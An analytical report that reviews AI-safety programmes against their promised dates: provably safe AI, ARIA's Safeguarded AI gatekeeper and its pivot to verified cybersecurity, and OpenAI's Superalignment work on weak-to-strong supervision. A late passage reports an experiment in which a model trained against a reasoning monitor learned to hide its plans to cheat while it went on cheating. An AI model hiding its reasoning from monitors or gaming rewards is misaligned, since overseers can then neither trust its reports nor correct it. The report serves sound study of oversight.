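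They also wrote that in two years an AI tool might need an afternoon to produce verified software, such as an industrial controller, that would take a team a year to build and test by ordinary means. The evidence is mixed. In a later talk, also titled *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2025) reported that AI's success rate at automatic verification had risen from 68% to 96% in a year. When AI had to write the code as well as the proof, it succeeded 82% of the time in Dafny, a language designed for verification, but 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean. Those rates do not show that AI can produce a whole verified industrial controller, or that anyone can specify one correctly.

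In the same document, Goldhaber and Omohundro sketched a hopeful scenario, which they did not present as a forecast. In 2025, groups would adapt Meta's next open model to generate verified software and hardware, and the world's software vulnerabilities would rapidly disappear. At the end of November 2025, Tegmark was describing work on a single messaging app, Signal.

AI that finds proofs has therefore arrived roughly on time, mainly because AI in general improved. The programme itself was supposed to contribute the world models and specifications, but its proponents published no dates or comparable measurements for these.

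### The unpickable lock

The eighth of 14 projects on Goldhaber and Omohundro's list was a mechanical lock with a proof that nobody can pick it. In an ordinary lock, the same parts sense the key's shape and check whether it is right, and lockpickers exploit this. Omohundro preferred designs that separate these steps, so that an attacker cannot reach any part that holds information about the correct key.

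Zac Hatfield-Dodds, a software engineer who had declined to co-author the 2024 framework paper, called the lock "a beautifully compact crux" for the whole approach. He offered to bet that nobody would attempt it, or that the attempt would fail. Omohundro declined, saying that he didn't bet and had claimed only that such projects should happen. A co-author of the framework paper accepted, staking $1,000 against $10,000 from Hatfield-Dodds.

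| Date | Condition | Result |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2026 | There is no formally verified design, or it lacks a proof that nobody can pick it mechanically, or fewer than three copies exist | Hatfield-Dodds wins |
| End of 2027 | Experts have made credible attempts to pick the lock and failed | The proponent wins |
| End of 2027 | Somebody has picked it | Hatfield-Dodds wins |
| Either | It is unclear whether anyone made the lock, or nobody credible tried to pick it | Each side gives half its stake to charity |

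The design must allow at least a thousand different secure keys, and attackers may study it beforehand. A member of the team that runs LessWrong agreed to arbitrate.

At these odds the proponent breaks even if his chance of winning is 1 in 11, or about 9%, so he could accept the bet without expecting a lock to be built. He later wrote that his estimate had fallen below 10%, because he had expected at least one relevant hardware project to start within six months and none had. He did not concede, since he was unsure how much AI alone might speed up the work. The first deadline is less than three months away, and a team starting now would need to design the lock, prove its security and make three copies.

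If Hatfield-Dodds wins because nobody tried, the result will be little evidence about whether such a lock is possible. He had offered to discuss a bet that counted only if someone registered an attempt, which would have tested the idea itself, but the final terms do not include that condition. The bet does test whether the agenda's supporters would build one of their smaller proposals within about two years.

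The discussion also showed how hard specifications are to write. Commenters asked whether a key-shaped device with pressure sensors and adjustable cuts would count as a pick. A proof covers only the attacks its definition includes, and people already disagreed about the definition of a pick for this lock.

### Modelling the world and paying for proofs

In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024) said he liked formal verification but that many papers on it "substantially over-claim". His objection to the framework was that safety depends on a system's social and technical surroundings as well as the system itself. He asked what a world model and a specification would look like for a biology laboratory, where they would have to stop dangerous work without stopping research that protects people from it.

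The physics is also hard to simulate. Kolly and Segerie thought the world model would need no more detail than quantum chemistry provides. A commenter who had worked on such simulations for years replied that simulating a cube of material one nanometre wide can occupy hundreds of processor cores for days.

One reply is that a safety model does not have to predict everything, because it can reject any action whose effects it cannot limit, just as a volume limit protects hearing without a theory of music. For human behaviour, Dalrymple and colleagues propose listing a range of things people might do and requiring the proof to hold for all of them. The drawback is that a cautious enough model will block much useful work, which would matter in the case of Hatfield-Dodds's laboratory.

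They also argue that an AI can be dangerous only if it can plan reliably, which requires a world predictable enough to model. This argument is weaker than it looks because an attacker needs only one plan that works, perhaps in a part of the world that happens to be simple, while the verifier has to account for every relevant effect of every permitted action. Their better argument is that all safety methods make assumptions about the world, and a formal model at least opens those assumptions to criticism.

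A model's errors also add up. If the chance that the model is wrong is at most ε at each step, a plan proved safe over n steps has at least a (1 − ε)ⁿ chance of being safe in reality. With one-minute steps and a one-in-a-million chance of error at each, the guaranteed probability of safety is about 99% over a week (10,080 steps) and 59% over a year. This is a strong reason for Dalrymple's time limits, but operators would have to renew the proof every week with an updated model.

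Computation is also a problem for proofs about neural networks. A common method tracks a range that must contain each value. If x is between 0 and 1, the simplest version calculates x − x from the worst cases, 0 − 1 and 1 − 0, and gives a range from −1 to 1, although the answer is always 0. Over the many operations of a large network, such errors can grow until the final range is too wide to be useful. More careful methods track how the values are related, but a critic pointed out that tracking every relation takes exponential time.

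Omohundro accepted that large networks might be the wrong thing to verify. He would let the network stay a black box and require it to write a smaller program, with a proof, that acts in its place. The same critic thought this would be "cripplingly uncompetitive" if it applied to every potentially dangerous use of AI, even after a huge effort to improve verification. A company using the unverified network directly would have a more capable product, so the approach probably needs a law or an agreement that binds competitors.

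Another commenter thought the provably secure infrastructure would take at least a "5-10-year Manhattan project", which would end in 2029 to 2034 at the earliest if it started in 2024. Omohundro answered that AI would do most of the work. The commenter accepted this but said that changing how people work and replacing physical equipment would cause the delay. Omohundro agreed that the human response was "the great unknown", and suspected that the big changes would begin only after AI had started to cause disasters.

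## ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme: planned milestones and what replaced them

Dalrymple's ideas received public funding when he became a programme director at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Amin and Wichers say in *Dominic Cummings’ "moonshot" agency awarded £52m to US tech firms* that the agency started in 2022, and they describe it as a British version of DARPA, the US defence research agency. Their criticism concerns other ARIA grants.

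The £59 million Safeguarded AI programme began in mid-2024 and is due to end in late 2027. By May 2026 ARIA had changed the programme's director, cancelled one of its three technical areas and redirected another. ARIA uses the title *Safeguarded AI* for the founding thesis, its replacement and most of the funding calls, so they are easiest to tell apart by date.

### The gatekeeper

AI companies often test a model by asking it a fixed list of questions and releasing it if few enough answers are unsafe. In the founding thesis, Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, objected that such a test can reveal a problem but says very little about questions nobody asked. He wanted a limit that holds for every plausible starting condition c in the place where the AI will work:

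for every c in I, P(the system behaves unsafely, given c) ≤ p.

The set I can be infinite, so no list of tests can establish the limit, and it has to be proved. The **gatekeeper** is the AI that would produce such proofs and keep another AI within agreed limits. The steps match those of his open agency architecture: a world model and specification that experts write with AI's help, a network trained for one task, and a proof that the network stays within the limit. The 2024 design would adapt frontier models (the most capable available) for each step and record the proof as a certificate that a much simpler program can check.

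On an electricity grid, the finished network might decide which power stations to run. A backup controller with stronger guarantees but weaker performance would take over whenever verification failed, and a monitor would compare incoming data with the model to detect when the real grid departed from it. The specification would count only harm that the AI causes, relative to what would have happened if it had done nothing, so a power cut that a storm would have caused anyway would not count.

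A type of certificate called a supermartingale can cover infinitely many cases with a short argument. Suppose the AI finds a danger score B for every state of the grid that is never negative, is at least 1 in any blackout, and never rises in expectation from one moment to the next. The chance of ever reaching a blackout is then at most the starting score, so a grid that starts at 0.001 has at most a 0.1% chance. Finding B may take an enormous search, but checking the three conditions is much easier, and nobody has to trust the AI that found it.

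Dalrymple relaxed the standard when he revised the thesis later in 2024. He also accepted estimates that are certain to be right only with unlimited computation, provided the method searches for worst cases. That is level 7 on the 2024 framework paper's scale for verifiers, one level below what he and his co-authors thought strong guarantees need. After a day of computing, an operator can't tell how wrong a level 7 estimate might still be.

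### Three claims to refute

Dalrymple gave each technical area a sceptical claim to disprove.

| Area | Sceptical claim | Promised demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Scaffolding | Nobody can formally specify what makes a system safe in the real world | A tool that lets experts who are not mathematicians write models and safety specifications, with a language and checker for proofs |
| Machine learning | Even with a specification, training an AI that provably meets it would not be economically competitive | In simulation, a controller for a complex system with proven limits on risk, which outperforms uncertified rivals and copes better with adverse events |
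| Applications | Even if such AI existed, the economy would adopt ordinary AI instead | An organisation that keeps such a system running in real production |

He thought success in any one area would make the programme valuable, and success in all three would reveal "a viable and scalable path to safe transformative AI". The areas also depended on one another. The machine-learning team needed a language for its proofs, and the application teams needed both the language and the trained controllers.

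### What the 2024 thesis promised

The main target for the end of the programme is "a compelling proof-of-concept demonstration, in at least one narrow domain". An AI controller or decision-support tool would have to beat existing operations on performance and robustness, in a field where full deployment would be worth billions of pounds. Dalrymple's examples of such fields were electricity grids, supply chains, clinical trials and mobile phone networks.

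The billions refer to the whole field's gain, not the demonstration's own earnings. They are also less demanding than they sound, because elsewhere in the thesis Dalrymple asked for fields worth hundreds of millions of pounds a year. At the 5.33% interest rate he used for other calculations, £200 million a year in perpetuity is worth about £3.75 billion today.

The wider hope has no calendar date and depends on scientists around the world agreeing on a route that uses frontier AI only inside systems with quantitative guarantees. They would have to believe that this route could protect humanity from rogue AI, would take less than 15 years, and would earn more than 5% of what unconstrained AI could earn in the meantime. Rival countries and companies might then agree to follow it. ARIA's three-and-a-half-year programme was meant to change what people believed about the route, and most of the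 work would come afterwards.

### Why 15 years

Dalrymple supported the hope with a game between two players, who might be countries or companies. Each decides whether to use its most powerful AI freely or only inside guaranteed systems. A player who holds back reduces the risk of a catastrophic accident, but for T years earns only a fraction α₀ of what unconstrained AI would bring. Once the dangerous period ends, it earns the full amount. With later earnings discounted at 5.33% a year, the share of the full value that it keeps is

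α = (1 − γᵀ) × α₀ + γᵀ, where γ = 1 ÷ 1.0533.

The thesis's figure marks three points. The fourth column applies the formula to them.

| | Years needed (T) | Earnings meanwhile (α₀) | Value kept (α) | Type of game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception in 2024 | 30 | 3% | 23% | Deadlock |
| Perception after a successful programme | 13 | 6% | 54% | Stag hunt |
| Reality after a successful programme | 10 | 20% | 68% | Stag hunt |

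In a deadlock, both players would rather race than have both hold back. In a prisoner's dilemma, both would gain if both held back, but each does better by racing, no matter what the other does. In a stag hunt, holding back is the best choice for a player who expects the other to do the same. The figure's boundaries between the three games correspond to keeping roughly 27% and 50% of the full value.

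The perceived wait matters far more than interim earnings. If the wait fell from 30 years to 13 and interim earnings stayed at 3%, a player would keep 52%, enough for a stag hunt. Doubling the earnings without shortening the wait would raise the share only from 23% to 26%.

The 15-year limit therefore looks like a requirement of the game. With interim earnings of 5%, the game becomes a stag hunt once the wait falls to a little over 14 years. The limit is how short the route must look for cooperation to make sense, and is not evidence of how long the route would take. Dalrymple stated his assumptions about the players' payoffs but gave no source for the 30, 13 or 10 years, and he did not say when the ten years would start. If they start when the programme ends, they run to late 2037.

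Even if players correctly believed the wait would be short, they might not cooperate. A stag hunt has a second stable outcome, in which everyone races because they expect the others to. Dalrymple put the chance that unconstrained AI ends in an accident at 50%, which he described as a minimally confident assumption. His sensitivity chart shows that the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma again when that chance is low enough, so players who think an accident is unlikely would have little reason to cooperate.

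### How the plan changed

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| February 2024 | Dalrymple publishes the first version of the thesis |
| Mid-2024 | The programme begins, with theory as the first area to receive funding |
| April 2025 | Nine teams are at work on first-phase application studies, and ARIA opens the machine-learning competition |
| 25 June 2025 | ARIA invites applications for the £18 million machine-learning award |
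| 28 November 2025 | ARIA explains why it has abandoned the award |
| First half of 2026 | ARIA cancels the second phase of applications and turns to cybersecurity |
| By 30 April 2026 | Nora Ammann replaces Dalrymple, who becomes technical adviser |
| May 2026 | Ammann publishes a new thesis, and ARIA opens a £20 million cybersecurity call |
| 1 September 2026 | Planned start of the first cybersecurity projects |
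| End of 2027 | Programme due to end |

### The £18 million award that nobody won

ARIA wanted one British nonprofit to host all the machine-learning work. The nonprofit would need security strong enough to stop models and methods from leaking, and a board that served humanity at large. Dalrymple wanted the secrecy because a method for building AI that reliably meets any specification would also work for harmful specifications.

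In April 2025, ARIA offered up to five teams a total of £1 million to spend three and a half months preparing plans, but warned that it might fund none of them (*Safeguarded AI*, April 2025). In June, it opened the competition for the main award, worth about 30% of the programme's budget (*Safeguarded AI*, June 2025). Applicants had until 1 October to submit up to 50 pages and show that other funders would contribute at least £3.6 million. The winner would work from the start of 2026 until the end of 2027.

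In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (November 2025), Dalrymple described how the competition ended. He had told Ammann, then the programme's technical specialist, and ARIA's chief technology officer that he would probably select no team. The technology officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?", and the chief executive soon agreed. Dalrymple recalled that this was close to the application deadline, which suggests that ARIA decided before the review planned for late October.

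His reason was that every frontier model of the previous twelve months had been more capable than he expected. He now thought many of the abilities the £18 million would have paid for would soon arrive "by default".

The evidence that AI progress sped up is good. Dalrymple pointed to a January 2026 update from METR, a nonprofit that measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete. METR reported that this length had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every 196 days since 2019. Ammann cites the same update in *Safeguarded AI*, the new thesis of May 2026. She also describes how Claude Opus 4.6, an AI model, rebuilt a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit by itself. She says this job would take human engineers 2 to 17 weeks.

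Faster progress may not have made the whole award unnecessary. Its four objectives were for AI to help experts write world models, reason consistently about those models, verify that a plan is safe, and train controllers that perform well and come with guarantees. The first three should benefit from general progress, because AI companies already work on formal code and proofs. These companies have much less reason to train specialised controllers that are easy to verify. Dalrymple claimed only that "many" of the abilities would arrive, and he didn't say which.

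ARIA had foreseen the problem and, in its June call, asked applicants to measure what off-the-shelf tools could already do on each objective, then predict how the results would change over two years through their own work and through general AI progress. Those predictions would have been useful evidence for the decision, but they don't appear in Dalrymple's account.

ARIA could still stop at little cost because it had committed at most £1 million to preparing the proposals, although the applicants also lost the time they had spent on them. Dalrymple expected to reject every team, but spending £18 million on work he thought others would soon do anyway would have been worse.

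The cancellation left gaps in the rest of the plan. The new nonprofit was supposed to approve the requirements for the scaffolding software in May 2026 and take over maintenance of the finished code around September 2027. In her thesis, Ammann lists maintenance and governance of the toolkit among the programme's open questions.

ARIA also moved the £18 million into an open-source toolkit that AI companies can use to train their models, instead of developing verification methods in private. Dalrymple called this "a win-win", since a proof checker gives a training signal that is hard to cheat. A program can pass a set of tests by accident or trickery because the tests don't cover every case, as a proof must. However, the training would also make the companies' general models more capable, and ARIA would have no control over how they use that ability.

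### From power grids to cybersecurity

ARIA originally planned to choose two to four application areas in July 2026 and have teams deliver deployable products or real pilots by the end of 2027. The agency announced on its *Safeguarded AI* programme page that it would not run this second phase. The existing studies could continue to their scheduled end, and a few might receive extensions.

Dalrymple had already given ARIA two reasons for moving towards software. Information technology projects show results sooner, which matters if AI is going to change society quickly, and people will need better tools to oversee AI systems that carry out long research tasks. His leading idea was a formally verified firewall to protect infrastructure such as power grids, water systems and air traffic control. These systems once communicated over dedicated wires but now often use the internet, where attackers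 can reach them.

DARPA had shown that such software can work. Its HACMS programme, led by Kathleen Fisher, now ARIA's chief executive, produced verified components that withstood sustained expert attacks on real vehicles, including a crewed helicopter. But verification is labour-intensive. According to ARIA's cybersecurity call, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), verifying the 9,300 lines of seL4, the core of an operating system, took about 27 person-years, or roughly 340 lines per person per year.

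ARIA wants AI to reduce this effort. Each "blue team" typically has two to four people and works in eight-week cycles. It builds and verifies a component for six weeks, a separate "red team" attacks it for a week, and everyone spends the last week reviewing the results and choosing the next target. Projects that started on 1 September 2026 would complete about eight cycles by the end of November 2027, which would give a four-person team 3.7 person-years for building. To verify something as large as seL4 in that time, the team would have to work about seven times as fast as seL4's original team. To do so in a single cycle, it would have to work nearly 60 times as fast.

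Proofs do not prevent every kind of attack, and ARIA excluded phishing, supply-chain compromise and physical side channels from the problem. It estimated that the remaining "pure cyber" attacks cause 30–40% of the worldwide cost of cyberattacks, and valued a robust solution to them at a trillion pounds a year or more. That is far above the billions in the original promise, but it assumes solving the whole problem everywhere, which no single component could do.

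Ammann, who had worked on the programme since before it began, took over from Dalrymple during this change. ARIA's *Term-limited by design* (2026) says Dalrymple had led the programme for almost three years. Directors normally serve three, with a possible extension of two. A standard term would have ended well before the demonstration planned for the end of 2027, so the director who promised it was never certain to be in charge by then. ARIA argues that short terms make directors decisive, and says its programmes are meant to outlive their founders.

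The central problem in her thesis is different: AI agents can now write software much faster than anyone can check it. She wants verification to catch up. The toolkit would include a database that accepts a new claim only if it passes a proof check, so that many AI agents could build on one another's work without trusting one another. She compares the ambition with Edgar Codd's 1970 relational model, the theory behind most of today's business databases.

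Ammann defines success by the end of 2027 as "credible proof points" on consequential systems and a toolkit that makes them possible. She also plans to keep redefining what counts as ambitious as AI improves. That is a sensible way to run a programme, but it gives outsiders less to check than Dalrymple's version, which required an AI system to outperform existing operations in a named field.

### What became unnecessary and what became unreachable

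In November 2025 ARIA said its "conviction in the vision" was unchanged, and described faster AI progress mainly as a reason not to fund work that others would do. Its 2026 documents also mention two losses.

Dalrymple's original design kept the most powerful models in a secure facility and released only the verified products they helped to make. The application projects were supposed to show that this was a much safer way to offer AI than a general-purpose chat service. ARIA now says that rapid progress has falsified "the hypothesis that high-risk dual-use AI might not be made openly available" (dual-use AI has both peaceful and harmful uses). A gatekeeper could still make a power grid's controller safer, but it couldn't stop somebody from attacking the grid with a model that is already public.

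The second is the agreement that the 15-year figure was meant to support. Ammann writes that timely international consensus on a gatekeeper workflow has become "less likely", and that the programme will work on society's resilience instead. She doesn't explain why, and the interview she refers readers to never mentions consensus.

The 2024 game can't explain it either. Even if unconstrained AI became so profitable that guaranteed systems earned almost nothing by comparison, a player who held back during a ten-year wait would still keep 59% of the full value, which is enough to make the game a stag hunt. The problem probably lies in the game's assumptions, such as that players believe the ten-year estimate and trust each other to wait.

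The new programme still serves part of the old purpose. Dalrymple's 2024 thesis included making society less vulnerable to rogue AI, and verified software for critical infrastructure would help with that. Such software would do much less to keep a powerful AI under control, although ARIA says one aim of its new projects is to contain AI agents.

The new plan also relies more on AI that behaves well. The original facility was designed to get useful work from models that might be unsafe to release. Ammann thinks AI agents can speed up verification without anyone trusting them blindly, but she accepts that the benefit depends on how aligned and reliable they are. One of her open questions is whether the programme should assume that frontier models will remain "reasonably steerable through 2030".

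### What the programme has produced

Most of the early work was theory. ARIA lists 22 theory projects under Safeguarded AI, with 15 marked active and seven closed. The closed projects include one led by Vanessa Kosoy, whose infra-Bayesianism was part of Dalrymple's earlier plan. ARIA doesn't say whether the closed projects were finished or stopped early.

The 22 groups were supposed to write a single dissertation-length definition of the languages for world models, specifications and proofs. ARIA's 2025 calls scheduled the full version for September 2026, when programmers would start to implement it. In May 2026 Ammann still described such a definition as a goal of the programme, and ARIA has not announced its completion on the programme page. The document matters more than the number of papers because programmers need a single language and have little use for separate theories.

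Ammann's reading list includes an April 2026 paper by Matteo Capucci and David Jaz Myers, who both lead funded theory projects. It is about combining Lyapunov functions, a type of certificate that proves a system will settle into a stable state, so that proofs about the parts yield a proof about the whole. This would help with systems such as power grids, which are too large to verify in one piece. The list also includes a 2024 paper on using neural networks to verify systems, co-written by Mirco Giacobbe, who leads the programme's project on supermartingale certificates.

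Ammann also lists CatColab, an online tool from the Topos Institute in which people build formal models together, as further reading. Myers's project belongs to Topos Research UK, but Ammann does not claim CatColab as a result of the programme. Besides supporting modelling, the professional-grade platform that ARIA planned would also have to store world models and check proofs about neural networks.

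The nine first-phase application teams studied what a gatekeeper would need in particular industries. University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) describes two of them. One planned to use the PRISM modelling tool to give guarantees for AI that manages business processes. The other, SAGEflex, concerns a future British grid with millions of electric cars, heat pumps and home batteries. AI agents could learn to coordinate these devices, but grid operators have not adopted the technique because it lacks safety guarantees. The team set out to produce the specifications, a series of test problems and a software platform.

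A third team, led by the start-up HASH, interviewed more than 80 people working in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes they described. ARIA says the team is now working with industrial partners. These studies prepared for the second phase, which no longer exists, so their value depends on whether someone else pays to build the systems.

The 2026 cybersecurity call funded more teams than the three to six blue teams and one red team ARIA had expected. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* funding announcement lists eight projects totalling £22 million, an average of £2.75 million each. The projects' targets include the code on millions of Android devices. More awards may follow, since ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* funding page still lists the call as open, and Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* notice gave 31 October 2026 as the next cut-off for proposals. If the £59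 million total still holds, ARIA has reassigned about two-thirds of the budget since November 2025, counting these awards and the £18 million moved to tooling.

So far the programme has consisted of theory, preparation and new funding. ARIA's programme page describes no AI system operating under a certificate from the programme's tools.

### Scoring the original milestones

| Original milestone | Due | Score |
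|---|---|---|
| The machine-learning nonprofit approves the software requirements | May 2026 | Dropped, because ARIA never funded the nonprofit |
| Full definition of the modelling, specification and proof languages | September 2026 | No announced delivery |
| Choice of two to four application areas for full products | July 2026 | Changed to cybersecurity |
| Working software for models, specifications and proof checking | August or September 2027 | Not yet due, with a wider scope |
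| Certified controller that beats its rivals in simulation | End of 2027 | Dropped as a separate programme goal |
| Deployable products or real pilots in the chosen areas | End of 2027 | Changed to verified cybersecurity components |
| Proof of concept in at least one narrow domain worth billions | End of 2027 | Changed, although a later result could still meet it |
| Global agreement on a route of under 15 years | No date | Condition not met, and ARIA now thinks it less likely in time |

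A verified firewall would meet the programme's new goal but not its original one. Dalrymple promised an AI system that would run or advise on a real operation better than current methods do. In the cybersecurity projects, AI helps to write software and prove it correct, but the finished component may contain no AI. ARIA still mentions grids, supply chains and clinical trials as possible demonstrations, and Ammann has left open the possibility of another applications call in 2027, though a team that started then would have at most a year.

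The pivot was a reasonable response to the evidence ARIA had. The agency published its reasons, and METR's measurements support its claim of faster progress. This unexpectedly fast progress may have saved the programme £18 million of machine-learning research, but it also removed much of the reason for building a gatekeeper around AI that the public could not yet use.

The cybersecurity projects have a new timeline of at most 15 months, ending in November 2027. Their results should be easier to judge than the thesis's "proof points", because each component has a declared threat model and a red team trying to break it. A successful attack might use a route that the specification left out, even if the proof was correct. Critics of guaranteed safe AI had pointed to this weakness from the start.

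## Two laboratory deadlines that fall in 2027

ARIA changed its programme because AI companies were moving faster than it had expected. Two of those companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, have set safety deadlines that fall in 2027. In July 2023 OpenAI gave itself four years to work out how to align superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. In April 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company aimed to detect most problems in AI models by 2027 through interpretability, the study of a neural network's internal workings. Unlike MIRI or ARC, both companies build frontier models, so they could apply a safety method as soon as it worked.

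### Four years to align superintelligence

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a new team led by Ilya Sutskever, the company's co-founder and chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment. The team's goal was to "solve the core technical challenges of superintelligence alignment in four years", which makes the deadline 5 July 2027. OpenAI was optimistic about reaching this target but called it incredibly ambitious and did not guarantee success. It thought superintelligence could arrive within the decade.

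In a footnote, OpenAI defined success as convincing the machine learning and safety community, with evidence and arguments, that the problem is solved. This test is strict because people outside the company have to accept the result, and few alignment programmes have set themselves one as strict. OpenAI also hoped that if it fell short, its findings would help everyone plan accordingly.

Developers train today's models largely on human ratings of their answers. This stops working once people can't tell good answers from bad ones, for instance when a model writes a million lines of complicated code. OpenAI planned to have an AI work on this problem. It would build a system roughly as good at alignment research as a person, run it on vast amounts of computing power, and use it to align more capable systems.

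To trust this automated researcher, the team needed a training method that works on tasks people find hard to judge. Part of the method was scalable oversight, in which AI assistants help with the judging. The team would then check the trained system by searching automatically for bad behaviour and for suspicious patterns inside the network. Finally, it would test these checks by deliberately training misaligned models and seeing whether the checks caught them.

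The plan looks circular because it uses AI to solve the problem of trusting AI. Defenders usually reply that people can still follow the work of a human-level system, and that each generation of AI would only have to supervise one slightly more capable than itself. This depends on a weak supervisor being able to get good behaviour out of a stronger model, which the team tested in its best-known experiment.

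### Small models supervising GPT-4

Nobody can yet study people supervising superhuman AI, so *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) used a small language model in place of the human supervisor and a large one, up to the size of GPT-4, in place of the superhuman AI. The computing power used for initial training varied about ten-million-fold across the models.

They first trained the small model on correct answers, then had it label new examples, mistakes included. They trained the large model on those flawed labels. For comparison, they also trained a copy of the large model on correct answers, which showed the best it could do. Their measure was

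gap recovered = (student − supervisor) ÷ (ceiling − supervisor).

If the supervisor scores 60%, its student 75% and a copy of the student trained on correct answers 90%, the student has recovered 15 of the 30 points, or half the gap. A student that only reproduced its supervisor's answers would recover nothing. Burns and colleagues hoped the student would do better than that because a large model has already learned much from its initial training, so the supervisor's labels might only need to show it which task to do.

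| Task | Gap recovered with simple training | What helped |
|---|---|---|
| 22 sets of language questions, on topics such as ethics and common sense | Over 20% even with very weak supervisors, and often over 50% for the largest students | Rewarding the student's confidence, which raised recovery from about 25% to nearly 80% across the widest gap |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, sometimes over 40% when the models were closer in size | A chain of models, each supervising a larger one |
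| Predicting which ChatGPT answers people prefer | About 10%, and almost never over 20% | Extra training on relevant text without labels, though a wide gap remained |

The confidence method changes what the student tries to minimise:

loss = (1 − α) × (disagreement with the supervisor's label) + α × (disagreement with the student's own best guess),

where α sets how far the student may trust itself. Suppose the supervisor's label is "no" but the student leans strongly towards "yes". Simple training pulls it towards "no", while the second term lets it keep its answer. This worked because students had been copying their supervisors' errors. Under simple training they agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right.

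The worst result came from reward modeling, the task closest to current practice. Companies train a reward model to predict which answers people prefer, then use its scores to train the assistant. Burns and colleagues concluded that this kind of training would probably work poorly for superhuman models without new techniques. They presented their own methods as proofs of concept and did not recommend deploying them.

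They also named two ways the real problem could be harder. A superhuman model will probably know a lot about how people think, so it may copy human errors more easily than GPT-4 copied a small model's. ARC's human simulator is an extreme case of this. GPT-4 was also trained on plenty of text by people who could do the tasks well, whereas a superhuman model's most advanced knowledge might not appear in anything a person has written.

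*Co-Supervised Learning* (2024) reports an image-recognition experiment in which a student recovered much of the gap between its supervisor's performance and its own potential when that gap was small, but little of it when the gap was large. Supervising a superintelligence would involve a large gap. A chain of supervisors is meant to break one large gap into several small ones. It improved the chess results, but in early tests it helped only slightly with language questions and not at all with predicting people's preferences.

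The experiment gave researchers an inexpensive, repeatable way to study a question that had been mostly theoretical. As an output milestone, it was a good start five months into a four-year programme, but the team no longer existed five months later.

### The team and its computers

Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team and reassigned its roughly 25 remaining members. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power.

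OpenAI had promised to dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to the effort over four years. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites about six people familiar with the team's work who said the team never came close to that share. The team received a much smaller quarterly budget, and executives routinely turned down its requests for more chips. Most of the sources said the shortage grew worse after Sutskever voted in November 2023 to fire chief executive Sam Altman, whom OpenAI soon rehired. One said the shortage had existed from the start. All spoke anonymously, and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions, but Leike's public statement supports their main point.

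The promise was also vague. One source told Kahn that the team never learned whether it meant 20% every year, 5% a year for four years, or very little until the fourth year. The phrase "secured to date" fixed the amount in July 2023, so the share would shrink as the company bought more chips. If OpenAI's total capacity had quadrupled, the promised fifth would have become a twentieth.

OpenAI later gave a different account in a letter to US senators, which BNN Bloomberg (2024) reported that August. It said it was still honouring its promise to devote 20% of its computing resources to safety research over several years. It also said the promise had always covered safety work throughout the company. Altman made the same claim in a post quoted by NDTV.

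The 2023 announcement supports part of this reading. In it, OpenAI dedicated the computing power to aligning superintelligence, called the new team its main bet on basic research, and said it expected many other teams to contribute. But it listed work on the safety of current models, such as ChatGPT, as additional to this effort. If the company now counts that work towards the 20%, it has changed the promise. Outsiders can't check whether OpenAI has kept even the broader version, because it gave no breakdown of the spending.

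After the team closed, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said they would put much more emphasis on testing the models the company was building. John Schulman, another co-founder, became scientific lead for alignment, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Dissolves ‘Superalignment Team,’ Distributes AI Safety Efforts Across Organization*. He left about three months later. Fortune (2024) also lists Collin Burns, Jan Hendrik Kirchner and Jeffrey Wu among that year's departures. Those three, Sutskever and Leike were five of the weak-to-strong paper's twelve authors.

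Some of the research continued. In June 2024 OpenAI published *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, a test of scalable oversight in which Nat McAleese and colleagues trained a model to point out mistakes in code. For naturally occurring mistakes, reviewers preferred the model's criticisms to human ones 63% of the time. In 2025 Bowen Baker and colleagues, some of whom had worked on the weak-to-strong paper, had GPT-4o read the written reasoning of a stronger model as it trained on coding tasks. GPT-4o was good at spotting plans to cheat, but when the researchers penalised the stronger model for such plans, it learned to leave them out of its written reasoning and often kept cheating.

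That experiment points to a risk for the 2023 plan, which needed checks that would keep working through many rounds of training. A check that detects misbehaviour well may stop working once developers train against it.

### A research intern and its successor

In the autumn of 2025 OpenAI published new dates. The Information reported that Jakub Pachocki, who had replaced Sutskever as chief scientist, predicted the company would have AI able to do research "on the level of a research intern" by September 2026 and more advanced AI researchers by March 2028.

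OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026) reports that the company met the first target date "according to our measurements". It defines an intern as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was running 3.1 workdays of AI agent time for every workday of human labour. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this ratio measures how much work people hand to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace.

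The success rates are more relevant to the claim. They rose between January and July for tasks of several lengths, but OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge success and left out sessions with an uncertain outcome. Over the most recent six months, people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Those tasks are much shorter than the few days in the definition. "Met" is a fair label for the September date as long as OpenAI's own qualification is included.

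These deadlines are for automating research, and meeting them would not achieve the 2023 goal. The 2023 plan was to build an automated researcher, show that it was aligned, and then use it to solve alignment. The newer target is a system that works on both deep learning and alignment under human supervision. Such a system could speed up the development of more capable AI without producing evidence that would convince the safety community that superintelligence is under control.

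OpenAI's March 2028 target for a capable automated researcher falls about eight months after the deadline it set in 2023 for solving alignment. If OpenAI still needs such a researcher before it can solve alignment, then on its own schedule the tool will arrive too late to meet that deadline. Even a solution found in March 2028 would have taken four years and eight months, an overrun ratio of about 1.2.

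OpenAI could still finish earlier by another method, but this seems unlikely given its recent statements. In September 2026 it wrote that it did not yet know how to safely reach full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors, while keeping those systems aligned. It added that it could not assume safety research would keep pace with AI's abilities. *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026), published the same day, called for stronger safeguards and international coordination.

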